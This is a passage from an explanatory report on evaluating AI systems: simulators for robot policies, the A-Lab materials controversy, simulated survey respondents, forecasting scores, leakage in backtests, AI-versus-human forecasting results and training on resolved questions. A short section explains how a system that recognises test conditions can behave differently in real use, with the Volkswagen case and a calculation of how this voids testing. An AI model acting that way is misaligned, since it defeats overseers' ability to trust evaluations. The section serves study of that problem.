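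Other recent simulators gave similar correlations. *WorldComposer* (2026) compared four types of policy on three tasks and found a correlation of 0.91. Its simulated success rates were close to the real ones in value as well as in ranking. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) covers objects that bend and squash, and the lowest correlation in its larger simulated tests was 0.897. To match the starting positions, a person moved the real objects until they lined up with a simulated image laid over the live camera picture.

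A simulator does best on scenes like those used to build it. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), a learned simulator's scores correlated strongly with real-world scores on four tasks and were slightly higher, but the 20 starting positions for each task came from the same distribution as the simulator's training data. *PolaRiS* (2025) used a harder test, with scenes its policies had not encountered in simulation, and also reported a strong correlation.

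All these correlations come from comparing policies that already existed. Developers who then repeatedly change a policy to raise its simulated score also favour changes that exploit the simulator's errors, much as a planner exploits errors in its own model. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between simulator and reality can make such gains misleading. To counter this, it tests each skill in many automatically generated scenes, so that a policy cannot easily specialise in the quirks of one.

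*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones. In its simplest form, this kind of estimate is

real success ≈ average of the simulated runs + average of (real − simulated) over the paired runs

The second term corrects the simulator's average error. The gain in precision depends on whether the simulator also predicts *which* starting positions will cause failure. Suppose a policy's true success rate is 55%. Fifty real trials alone give a standard error of 7 percentage points. Adding 1,000 runs from a simulator that wrongly predicts success for 5% of starting positions, and is right about the rest, cuts this to about 3.4 points. If the simulator wrongly predicts success for 35% of positions, the extra runs only reduce the standard error to 6.8 points.

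### A scheduling rule that worked

Google tested a scheduling rule in simulation and then measured it across its data centres. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the work. The paper is named after a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions are changed further.

AlphaEvolve searched for a short formula to decide which of Google's machines should run each incoming job. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept another job even if half its processors are idle, so a poor choice strands capacity. The formula scores each available machine based on its free processing power and memory and on what the job needs. A simulator tested each candidate formula on records of past workloads. The researchers then checked the best one on recent workloads that the search had not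 used, and it outperformed the rule Google was already using. After Google introduced the formula everywhere, measurements across the fleet agreed with the simulator. The formula recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources, which would otherwise have been stranded.

The figure comes from the company itself, but there are good reasons why this simulation worked. The jobs were real, and a job needs about the same amount of memory on any machine, so old records were still a fair test of a new rule. The formula also chose only among machines that Google's scheduler had already found suitable, which limited the harm it could do. Last year's sales would be a poor test of a new price at a bread shop, because customers respond to the price.

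### When the real measurement is in doubt

Testing a prediction in the real world helps only if someone interprets the result correctly. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory run by a group at Berkeley, shows how this can go wrong. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

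The targets came from databases of computed materials, and all were predicted to be stable or nearly so. Programs trained on published chemistry proposed recipes, and robots mixed the powders, heated them and X-rayed the products. Each crystal structure scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks, and software compared the measured pattern with the one expected for the target. If less than half of the product seemed to be the target, another algorithm proposed a new recipe.

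In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the patterns and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one problem in 35 of the 36 products that the lab had classed as full successes. In 18 of them, the calculated pattern fitted the data very poorly. In 24, they found no evidence that the atoms had the predicted arrangement, and chemists already knew of a version of the compound with a more random arrangement.

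In the computed structure of one target, Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy fixed, separate positions. That arrangement should produce an extra peak at about 21° in the X-ray pattern, but the measured pattern had none. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the lab had made a long-known mixture in which the two metals share the same positions at random. For another target, which contained tin, antimony and lead, the ordered and random arrangements give almost identical patterns, so X-rays alone could not show which one the lab had made.

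The simulation and the measurement shared a weakness. The databases held only ordered structures, because the calculations cannot place a fraction of an atom at a position. The lab's software derived the expected X-ray patterns from those same structures, so an error in the prediction could carry over into its test.

The A-Lab team's 2026 *Author Correction* explains that "new" had meant new to the lab's prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team re-analysed the patterns by hand, and independent reviewers checked the work. This process confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and left the other four inconclusive. The team also dropped a compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected article reports 36 successes among 57 targets, a different list from the 36 products that Leeman and colleagues criticised.

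The correction withdraws the claim of novelty but keeps the claim that the lab made most of its targets. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as success, since Szymanski and colleagues accept a partly disordered version of a target, while Leeman and colleagues do not accept it as the predicted material.

In the corrected results, predicted stability showed no clear relation to whether the lab could make each of the 57 targets. All of them had already passed a filter for stability, so this does not mean the filter is useless. Slow reactions hindered 11 of the 17 failed targets, and a calculation of which compound is stable does not show how quickly it will form.

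### Simulated people

A shop could ask a language model to play 1,000 customers before trying a new price. As with the robot results, simulated people often respond in the right direction but get the details wrong. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 survey experiments in the United States. Its predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured ones, but tended to be too large. It did as well on unpublished studies that it could not have memorised.

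Detailed information about a person helps a model predict their answers. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and gave a model the transcripts. The model matched about 69% of each person's answers to a standard social survey. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the model was about 85% as accurate as they were. However, a two-hour interview costs far more than a survey, and a model that predicts opinions may not predict purchases as well.

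Without such interviews, simulated people can be too alike. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT to answer as people of various ages, incomes and political views. Its average ratings of social and political groups were close to those in a large American survey, but its individual ratings varied less. The relations between people's characteristics and their ratings often differed from those in the survey, and the same question gave different results three months later.

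A simulation that gets the average right but has too little variation could lead a shop to make a costly mistake. Suppose the most that real customers would pay for a loaf is spread evenly between $1.75 and $3.75, while every simulated customer would pay at most $2.75, so the averages agree. At $3, about 38% of real customers would buy a loaf, but no simulated customers would. At $2.50, about 63% of real customers would buy one, compared with all of the simulated customers.

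Gui and Toubia (2023) showed in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that when the price in the question changes, a model may infer that other things have changed too, such as competitors' prices. The simulated experiment then no longer isolates the effect of the price. Telling the model that the price varies as part of an experiment improved the results, but real shoppers do not get that information.

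All four studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer models may do better. A shop can test a model by asking it to predict the results of price changes the shop has already made, provided those results were never published where the model could have learned them. The shop needs a field trial to test a price that nobody has charged.

### When a system recognises the test

A test shows how a system behaves under test conditions, but a system that can distinguish those conditions from real use may behave differently in real use. A good score then reveals little about real use. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that detected an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40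 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The test was easy to detect because it followed a fixed routine, which let regulators compare cars.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but an AI system can acquire similar behaviour through training. If tests contain invented company names or unusually tidy data, and training rewards careful behaviour in such settings, the system may learn to be careful only when those signs are present. Conversely, in a simulated business such as Vending-Bench, a model that treats the money as imaginary may take risks that it would avoid with a real account.

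Suppose one system in ten has a fault that makes it fail half of its tests, and sound systems always pass. After ten passes in a row, the chance that a system is faulty falls from 10% to about 1 in 9,000. Now suppose that faulty systems recognise nine tests in ten as tests and always pass those. After ten passes, the chance of a fault is still about 6%. If they recognise every test, the chance stays at 10% however many tests a system passes.

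Developers can look for signs that distinguish tests from real use by training a separate program to tell records of the two apart. If the program can do this, the tested system may be able to as well. Even if the program fails, the system may still rely on signs that the program missed. Building tests from real past work removes some of these signs. Comparing test results with later behaviour in use can reveal a difference even when nobody knows what caused it.

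## Scoring forecasts after the event

Suppose the bread shop's system gives an 80% chance that customers will want more than 30 loaves tomorrow, and they want 28. The forecast may still have been good, because an event with an 80% chance fails to happen one time in five. Researchers can't rerun the day to check, so they test the forecaster by scoring its probabilities on many different events and averaging the scores.

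### Two scores that reward honesty

The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the squared difference between the stated probability p and the result y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25 on every question and requires no knowledge of the subject.

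The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is never above zero, and scores closer to zero are better. An 80% forecast scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 99.99% has almost the same Brier score as one who said 99%, but a logarithmic score twice as bad (−9.2 compared with −4.6).

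With either score, forecasters do best on average by stating what they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term is the same whatever the forecaster states, and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 80% can expect a score of 0.16 for stating 80%, 0.20 for stating 100% and 0.25 for stating 50%. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a score as *strictly proper* if stating the true probabilities always gives a better expected score than stating anything else. Counting how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50% is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 51% and 99% then get the same credit.

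A prize for first place can remove the incentive to forecast honestly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which many questions depend on one election. If the election is a coin toss and decides every answer, an honest forecaster says 50% each time and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A forecaster who treats one candidate as certain to win scores 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, but beats the honest forecaster half the time. The winner of a real contest in 2022 admitted to choosing answers to maximise the chance of winning.

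### Calibration is only half of it

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that it rains on about 80% of the days with an 80% forecast. Calibration does not require much knowledge. Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 20% every day is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16, but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Another forecaster says 80% on 20 of the days, 16 of which turn out wet, and 5% on the other 80, four of which turn out wet. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better score of 0.07. The difference comes entirely from telling wet days from dry ones, which meteorologists call *resolution*.

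Judging forecasters by calibration alone can favour the less useful one. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave with 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the rest. The second forecaster is less well calibrated, because one in five of the front-runners became pope rather than one in ten, but has a better Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

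Both of those scores look much better than 0.25 only because almost every answer was an easy "no". Brier scores from different sets of questions are therefore comparable only after adjusting for difficulty. The average also gives little credit for skill on rare events. In another of the paper's examples, half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event but guesses on the coin tosses scores 0.125. A forecaster with no special knowledge of the rare events who lowers the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.15 does better, scoring about 0.10 overall.

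### How a backtest leaks the answer

The cleanest test is to ask about events that have not happened yet and score the answers once the outcomes are known. *ForecastBench* (2024), which introduced one of the main live benchmarks, uses only questions that are still open when a system submits its forecasts. But a developer who changes a system may wait months to learn whether the change helped. A *backtest* gives the result at once. The developer picks a past date, tries to restrict the system to information from before that date, and asks about events that have happened since.

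Several early claims that AI had matched human forecasters came from backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, compared with 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). The system's raw score was 0.0999, and it beat the crowd only after its probabilities were statistically rescaled. The crowd's probabilities were not rescaled. An informal check on other questions did not reproduce the result, and some of the articles the system retrieved may have contained information from after the forecast date.

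The choice of questions can give answers away even if the system reads nothing. In 2021, it was reasonable to ask whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. In a backtest run in 2025, the answer has to be "no", because a "yes" could not have been settled until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of flaw in at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and at least 10% in another. It can be avoided by using only questions that could have resolved either way by the time of the test. Questions written afterwards from news stories have a different flaw. One example is whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. On one set of such questions, even weak classifiers got more than 80% of the yes-or-no answers right.

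A model may also have read about the outcome during training, which can inflate its score. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) trained two copies of one model on the same material, except that one copy's invented news documents about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes and the other's did not. On questions with no documents, the two copies scored about the same. One document stating the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, 16 improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. The gain was larger on harder questions. With 64 documents, it was 0.010 on the easiest fifth and 0.128 on the hardest fifth.

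Even a faint memory of the outcome can improve a forecast's score substantially. If a leak moves the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the true result, the error shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size, and the Brier score to (1 − w)² times its original value. Suppose a system would have given a 40% chance to an event that happened, for a score of 0.36. If a half-remembered headline moves it halfway to certainty, its forecast rises to 70% and its score falls to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement.

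The usual check for leaked outcomes compares a model's scores before and after its *training cutoff*, the date at which its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie tried a version of this check on five leading models, using only questions that resolved after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still failed, because they did better on the older questions, for which their training data was more up to date, a legitimate advantage. A sudden jump exactly at the cutoff is better evidence of a leak. Zhang and Stadie found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose advantage over archived live forecasts by older models was 0.078 larger just before its cutoff than just after. That estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and a comparison with models from other companies gave a smaller jump that could be due to chance.

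Search can also leak information from after the forecast date. Developers usually restrict results to pages from before that date, but publishers edit old pages without changing the date, and sidebars and comments show current news. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even when old pages are unchanged, their ranking can reveal later events because it comes from today's search engine. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 gave prominence to the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic.

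Leaked outcomes can greatly improve a model's score. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), a model that read only clean documents scored 0.24 (lower is better), no better than without search and barely better than always saying 50%. It scored 0.108 with documents that strongly or directly revealed the outcome. The experimenters chose those documents because they contained leaks, so the difference shows how much a leak can help, not how much an ordinary search does. *ForecastGym* (2026) tested the date filters of several search providers and found leaks in all of them. Google's Gemini scored 0.137 and 0.080 with filtered results from two of the providers, far better than any model or the prediction market did on evidence collected before the events.

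A more reliable fix is to save the pages that serve as evidence while the question is still open. Developers can then test new systems on the saved copy, as long as those systems' training data predates the outcome.

### AI against crowds and experts in late 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as expert humans on live questions that resolve within months. The evidence that they can beat a prediction market's price is much weaker.

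ForecastBench compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, people with exceptional forecasting records. Each round has 500 questions, half from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and half generated from databases on subjects such as share prices and armed conflicts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the best one, from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41. The institute said the results fitted parity better than a win for AI. The comparison also relied on extrapolation, because the superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024.

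The leaderboard's difficulty-adjusted scale runs from 0 to 100, according to Epoch AI, where 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. On 11 August 2026, Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, that both could see a recent market price for each question, and that submitting that price would have earned 70.9. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters each came close. ForecastBench's own models scored 68.1 when they saw the price and 51.5 when they did not, so most of their apparent skill came from the market.

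The human data are also limited. The 39 superforecasters made forecasts only once, in July 2024, and 57 of their market questions have resolved. Their Brier score on those questions was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* still reported the superforecasters ahead on market questions, by 80.3 to 75.8. Their forecasts did not change between April and August. Dominus attributes their fall to newer questions being harder, because the scale depends on the difficulty of the whole pool of questions.

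Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputes the claim that AI systems have reached parity with them. Its *Not So Fast* argues that an AI system anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards an end to US Federal Reserve interest rate rises, while the superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. This is weak evidence because it is a single episode chosen by a company with an interest in the result, but a system that mostly copies market prices does have nothing to offer on questions that have no market.

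In its tournaments, the forecasting platform Metaculus hides the experts' forecasts from the bots so that the bots cannot copy them. A team of the ten best bots competes against a team of ten professional forecasters. The head-to-head score is based on the logarithmic score. It is 0 for a tie and negative when the professionals do better.

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
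|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The spring tournament had 297 questions, and the two teams shared 99 of them. The professionals did better on 64% of the shared questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which reports a p-value of 0.935. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that season, down from nine in the spring. Adding weaker bots lowered the bot team's score, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

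In September 2026, an AI system for the first time won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that other AI systems came second and fifth, and that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

Ye and colleagues report that their method of training on resolved questions improved one model's Brier score on FutureX, another forecasting benchmark, from 0.612 to 0.528 on questions from March to May 2026. These questions have several possible answers and the score adds up the errors on all of them, so spreading the probability evenly scored 0.680, rather than the 0.25 usual for yes-or-no questions. The scores don't show how the model compares with human experts.

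*ForecastGym*, which used evidence saved from before the events, found that current models were less accurate than the market. When Gemini's forecast started from the market price and kept about half of the difference between that price and its own estimate, its Brier score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's.

### How many questions it takes

A difference of 0.01 in score is small but worth having. Metaculus's professionals beat the strategy of always saying 50% by about 0.13, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* Figures in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* imply that the best language models' scores improved by 0.015 over about a year, so 0.01 is roughly eight months of progress.

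Suppose one forecaster's true average score is better than another's by 0.01, and the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.1. After n independent questions, the standard error of the average difference is 0.1/√n. With 100 questions, the standard error is 0.01, as large as the difference. With 400, it is 0.005, so a measured difference of 0.01 would be two standard errors above zero. But the measured difference will fall below 0.01 about half the time by chance, so 400 questions give only about a 50% chance of a result that clear. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 800 questions.

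Questions that share a cause provide less information than independent ones. If one election decides five of the answers, a forecaster who misjudges it gets all five wrong. If the questions come in groups of five, and the score differences within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times as large as it would be for independent questions. A test that would need 400 independent questions therefore needs 1,200 of these.

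In Metaculus's spring tournament, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the teams ran from −4.87 to 2.37 points over 99 shared questions, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the true gap were 1.25 points, it would take about 840 shared questions for the gap to reach two standard errors. At the same spread, a gap of 0.26 points, like the one measured in the summer, would take nearly 20,000. The summer result therefore cannot show which team is better, although it makes a gap like the 20-point one of 2025 very unlikely.

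The top score on a leaderboard tends to overstate that entry's skill, an effect called the optimizer's curse. If all 527 ForecastBench entries were as good as the market, about 13 would still appear significantly better by chance, and much of the top entry's lead would be due to luck. Testing the top entry again on new questions removes this bias.

### Tomorrow's rain and the next decade

Weather forecasters have unusually many results to check their forecasts against. They can score a forecast of tomorrow's rain within a day, so one weather station provides 365 results a year. These results are not fully independent, since a wet spell can last a week, but a service with many stations can still detect a small improvement within a season. It can also plot how accuracy falls as it forecasts further ahead. Weather forecasts become no better than chance about 15 days ahead, because small disturbances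 in the atmosphere grow until they dominate.

A forecast about an event ten years away cannot be scored for ten years. Asking 400 such questions at once does not shorten the wait, and a single war or pandemic could decide many of the answers. By then, the AI system that made the forecasts will be long out of use. Good scores over short periods, such as the roughly four months of the Metaculus Cup, are only indirect evidence of long-range skill, because accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. A 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which the *Hindustan Times* article describes, found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. A forecaster at Mantic, a British AI forecasting company, thinks people still forecast better than AI over several years, but capable AI forecasters have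 not existed long enough for anyone to test this properly.

*Consistency checks* are a partial substitute because they don't require outcomes. The tester asks a system several related questions and looks for answers that cannot all be right. If the bread shop's system gives a 60% chance that customers will want more than 30 loaves and a 40% chance that they will want more than 20, at least one number is wrong, whatever happens tomorrow. Such errors can cost money. A system that gives an event and its opposite a 60% chance each would pay 60 cents for a bet on each one that returns $1 if it wins. It would spend $1.20 and always get back $1.

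*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that tests ten such rules, including whether rewording a question changes the answer. It also describes a bot that won a Metaculus tournament partly by answering questions about neighbouring possibilities. If the question was whether the economy would first shrink in the autumn, the bot also considered the summer and winter. However, passing the checks is little evidence of accurate forecasting, because a system can give 50% to every event and 50% to its opposite, and so be consistent on those pairs, without using any information about the events.

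### Why a good forecast is not yet a good plan

A more accurate forecaster can lead the shop to a worse decision. An extra loaf is worth buying if its chance of selling is above one in three. Suppose the true chance is 35%, and one system forecasts 32% while another forecasts 60%. The 32% forecast is far more accurate, with an expected Brier score about 0.06 better. But a shop that relies on it doesn't buy the loaf, while a shop that relies on the 60% forecast does and earns an average of five cents on it. The loss is small here because the true chance is close to the break-even point. The better Brier score doesn't guarantee a better decision because the score in effect averages over every possible break-even point with equal weight, while this shop has only one.

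Planning requires some forecasts that ordinary scoring can't check, because they concern options the planner didn't choose. A shop that charges one price for bread each day can score its sales forecast for that price, but not its forecasts for the prices it rejected. Forecasts can also change the events they predict. For example, a shop that expects few sales may stock too little bread to sell more.

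## Learning from outcomes

Developers can use the results of past forecasts to improve later ones. Suppose the bread shop orders 40 loaves and sells 30. The shop's AI system can learn from that result in two ways. Training can adjust the system's *weights*, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its output, which affects every later forecast. Or the shop can add "ordered 40, sold 30" to the text the system reads before placing the next order. The system may then revise its plan after a single result, but its weights stay the same, and it loses the information if someone clears the text.

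### Training on resolved questions

*Outcome-based reinforcement learning* rewards a model based on what actually happened rather than how good its answer looked. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money.

1. Researchers take a question that has already resolved and pick a random date between its opening and its scheduled close.
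2. They collect news headlines from before that date.
3. The model reads the question and the headlines and answers several times. Each time it writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability p.
4. A program looks up the result y, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.
5. Each answer earns a reward of −(p − y)², the Brier score with a minus sign, so the best possible reward is 0.
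6. The program compares each reward with the average for that question, then adjusts the weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.
7. Training moves on to the next question in date order and never repeats one.

Suppose the model answers 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.16, −0.09, −0.04 and −0.01, with an average of −0.075, so training favours the 80% and 90% answers, and 90% most of all. If the event doesn't happen, training favours 60% most, and more strongly than it favoured 90% in the first case. For events with an 80% chance of happening, the 80% answer gains the most on average.

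### Better forecasts, but still behind the market

Turtel and colleagues trained a fairly small model on 10,000 real questions and either 90,000 or 100,000 computer-generated ones (the paper gives both figures). Before training, the model had a Brier score of 0.215 on 1,265 test questions (lower is better). After training, combining seven of its answers gave a score of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. This closed about 40% of the gap between the original model and the market.

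The trained model still made money in simulated bets against those prices. On every question, it bought one share of the side that its forecast implied was undervalued, paying the quoted price plus one cent and receiving $1 if that side won. It spent $433 and made a $52 profit. A forecaster that is less accurate than the market overall can still profit if it is right often enough when it disagrees with the price. Nearly all the profit came from questions where the market probability was between 40% and 60%.

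If the bets were independent, luck would typically move the total by about $14 in either direction, so luck alone is unlikely to explain a total of $52. But luck matters more when questions share a cause, and the simulation assumed that someone would always sell at the quoted price.

*Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) generated its questions automatically from dated news. A separate model, which could see later news but not the forecasts, determined the outcomes. The forecasting model gave four answers to each question, and the reward was the logarithmic score. After training on 5,120 questions, the model's Brier score on 293 human-written questions from Metaculus improved from 0.247 to 0.179. A model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. The untrained model had barely beaten a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, so it had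 a lot of room to improve. All the training used past events, so the study did not test a system that keeps learning while in use.

In both studies, someone other than the model chose the evidence. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search the web and read pages during training, with filters to remove later information. After training on about 2,100 questions, the model submitted a forecast almost 100% of the time, up from 79%, and attempted 2.25 searches per question, down from 3.8. The researchers report that it scored better than every leading model they tested, with a Brier score of 0.254 compared with 0.256 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

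That lead is too small to rank the two systems. If the score difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.1, a gap of 0.002 would take 10,000 independent questions to reach two standard errors, and the test had only 265. Both models also did slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%. The test scored each unanswered question 0.25, so a system that answered nothing would have come first.

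The questions were hard because the researchers excluded those on which the market was nearly certain. Even so, the market scored 0.189. A better-supported result is that the trained model roughly matched Opus 4.5 at about 5% of the cost (1 cent per question instead of 24).

One outcome can also be used to train a model on several forecasts. In AlphaBet, the training method from Ye and colleagues, a model forecasts the same event on several dates, using only the news available on each date, and each forecast is scored against the eventual result. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. On a benchmark called Forecast-Dojo, where scores run higher because questions can have more than two possible answers, the original model scored 0.731 (lower is better). Training on one date per event reduced this to 0.668, and training on several dates reduced it to 0.626. The extra dates helped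 most with early forecasts, lowering the score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before resolution but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

Ye and colleagues also measured separately how training affected finding evidence and using it. They gave the same readers articles found by the original model and by the trained one, and the readers scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles. When both models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities. The trained model's forecasts were still worse than the crowd's.

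### Why forecasts drift towards 0% and 100%

Training can make a forecaster overconfident even when the reward favours honest probabilities. One cause is a standard step in *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a common training method. GRPO subtracts the average reward for a question from each reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of that question's rewards. The division makes rewards from different tasks comparable, but it also shrinks the penalty for a confident mistake.

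In the example with answers of 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.057 if the event happens and 0.168 if it doesn't. Dividing the rewards by these standard deviations cuts the weight of the surprising result, where the event doesn't happen, to about a third of what it was relative to the expected result. If the event's true chance is 80%, the 90% answer now gains the most on average.

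Ye and colleagues derived a general formula for this distortion. With a large group of answers, training aims at a probability proportional to q/σ, where q is the true probability of an outcome and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards when that outcome occurs. For the example, this gives

(0.8/0.057) / (0.8/0.057 + 0.2/0.168) ≈ 0.92

so training aims at about 92% instead of 80%. The distortion can also make forecasts too cautious, depending on how the answers are spread. In Ye and colleagues' experiments it made them too extreme. Accuracy in picking the likeliest outcome hardly changed, but the probabilities got worse.

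Turtel and colleagues saw the same drift. With the standard method, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model's output described it as extremely unlikely that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, and gave a probability of 0.000. Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme, but some answers mixed Chinese with English or broke down into gibberish. The researchers then deducted reward for gibberish, text in the wrong language and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

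Repeating questions is another cause of extreme forecasts. Once an event has happened, the best-scoring answer is 100%, and a model trained on the same question again can memorize that answer instead of learning to forecast. Turtel and colleagues therefore used each question only once.

The reward can also depend partly on a market price. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier method that counted a forecast as correct if it was up to 15 percentage points from the market price in the direction of the result. If the market price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% was correct. But a model that learns only from prices is unlikely to forecast better than the market.

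### A laboratory that revised its recipes

An AI system can also revise a plan between experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory run by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to lower the cost of *cell-free protein synthesis*, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and chemicals instead of in living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, and a program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots made the remaining mixtures and measured how much protein each produced. GPT-5 then used the measurements to design the next round.

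The experiment ran for six rounds over six months. People changed the conditions along the way.

| Round | Plates of mixtures | What people changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | Adjusted some stock solutions so that robots could dispense them accurately |
| 2 | 32 | Supplied the results of round 1 |
| 3 | 64 | Began adding ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Improved the DNA and cell extract; gave GPT-5 web access, analysis tools, more data and a paper describing the best existing recipe |
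| 5 | 62 | Kept a similar set-up |
| 6 | 128 | Selected designs using a scoring guide written by experts |

The paper reports 29,527 different mixtures on these 480 plates, and elsewhere gives a total of 36,000 on more than 580 plates. The lowest cost per gram of protein fell in every round. The cheapest final mixture cost $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

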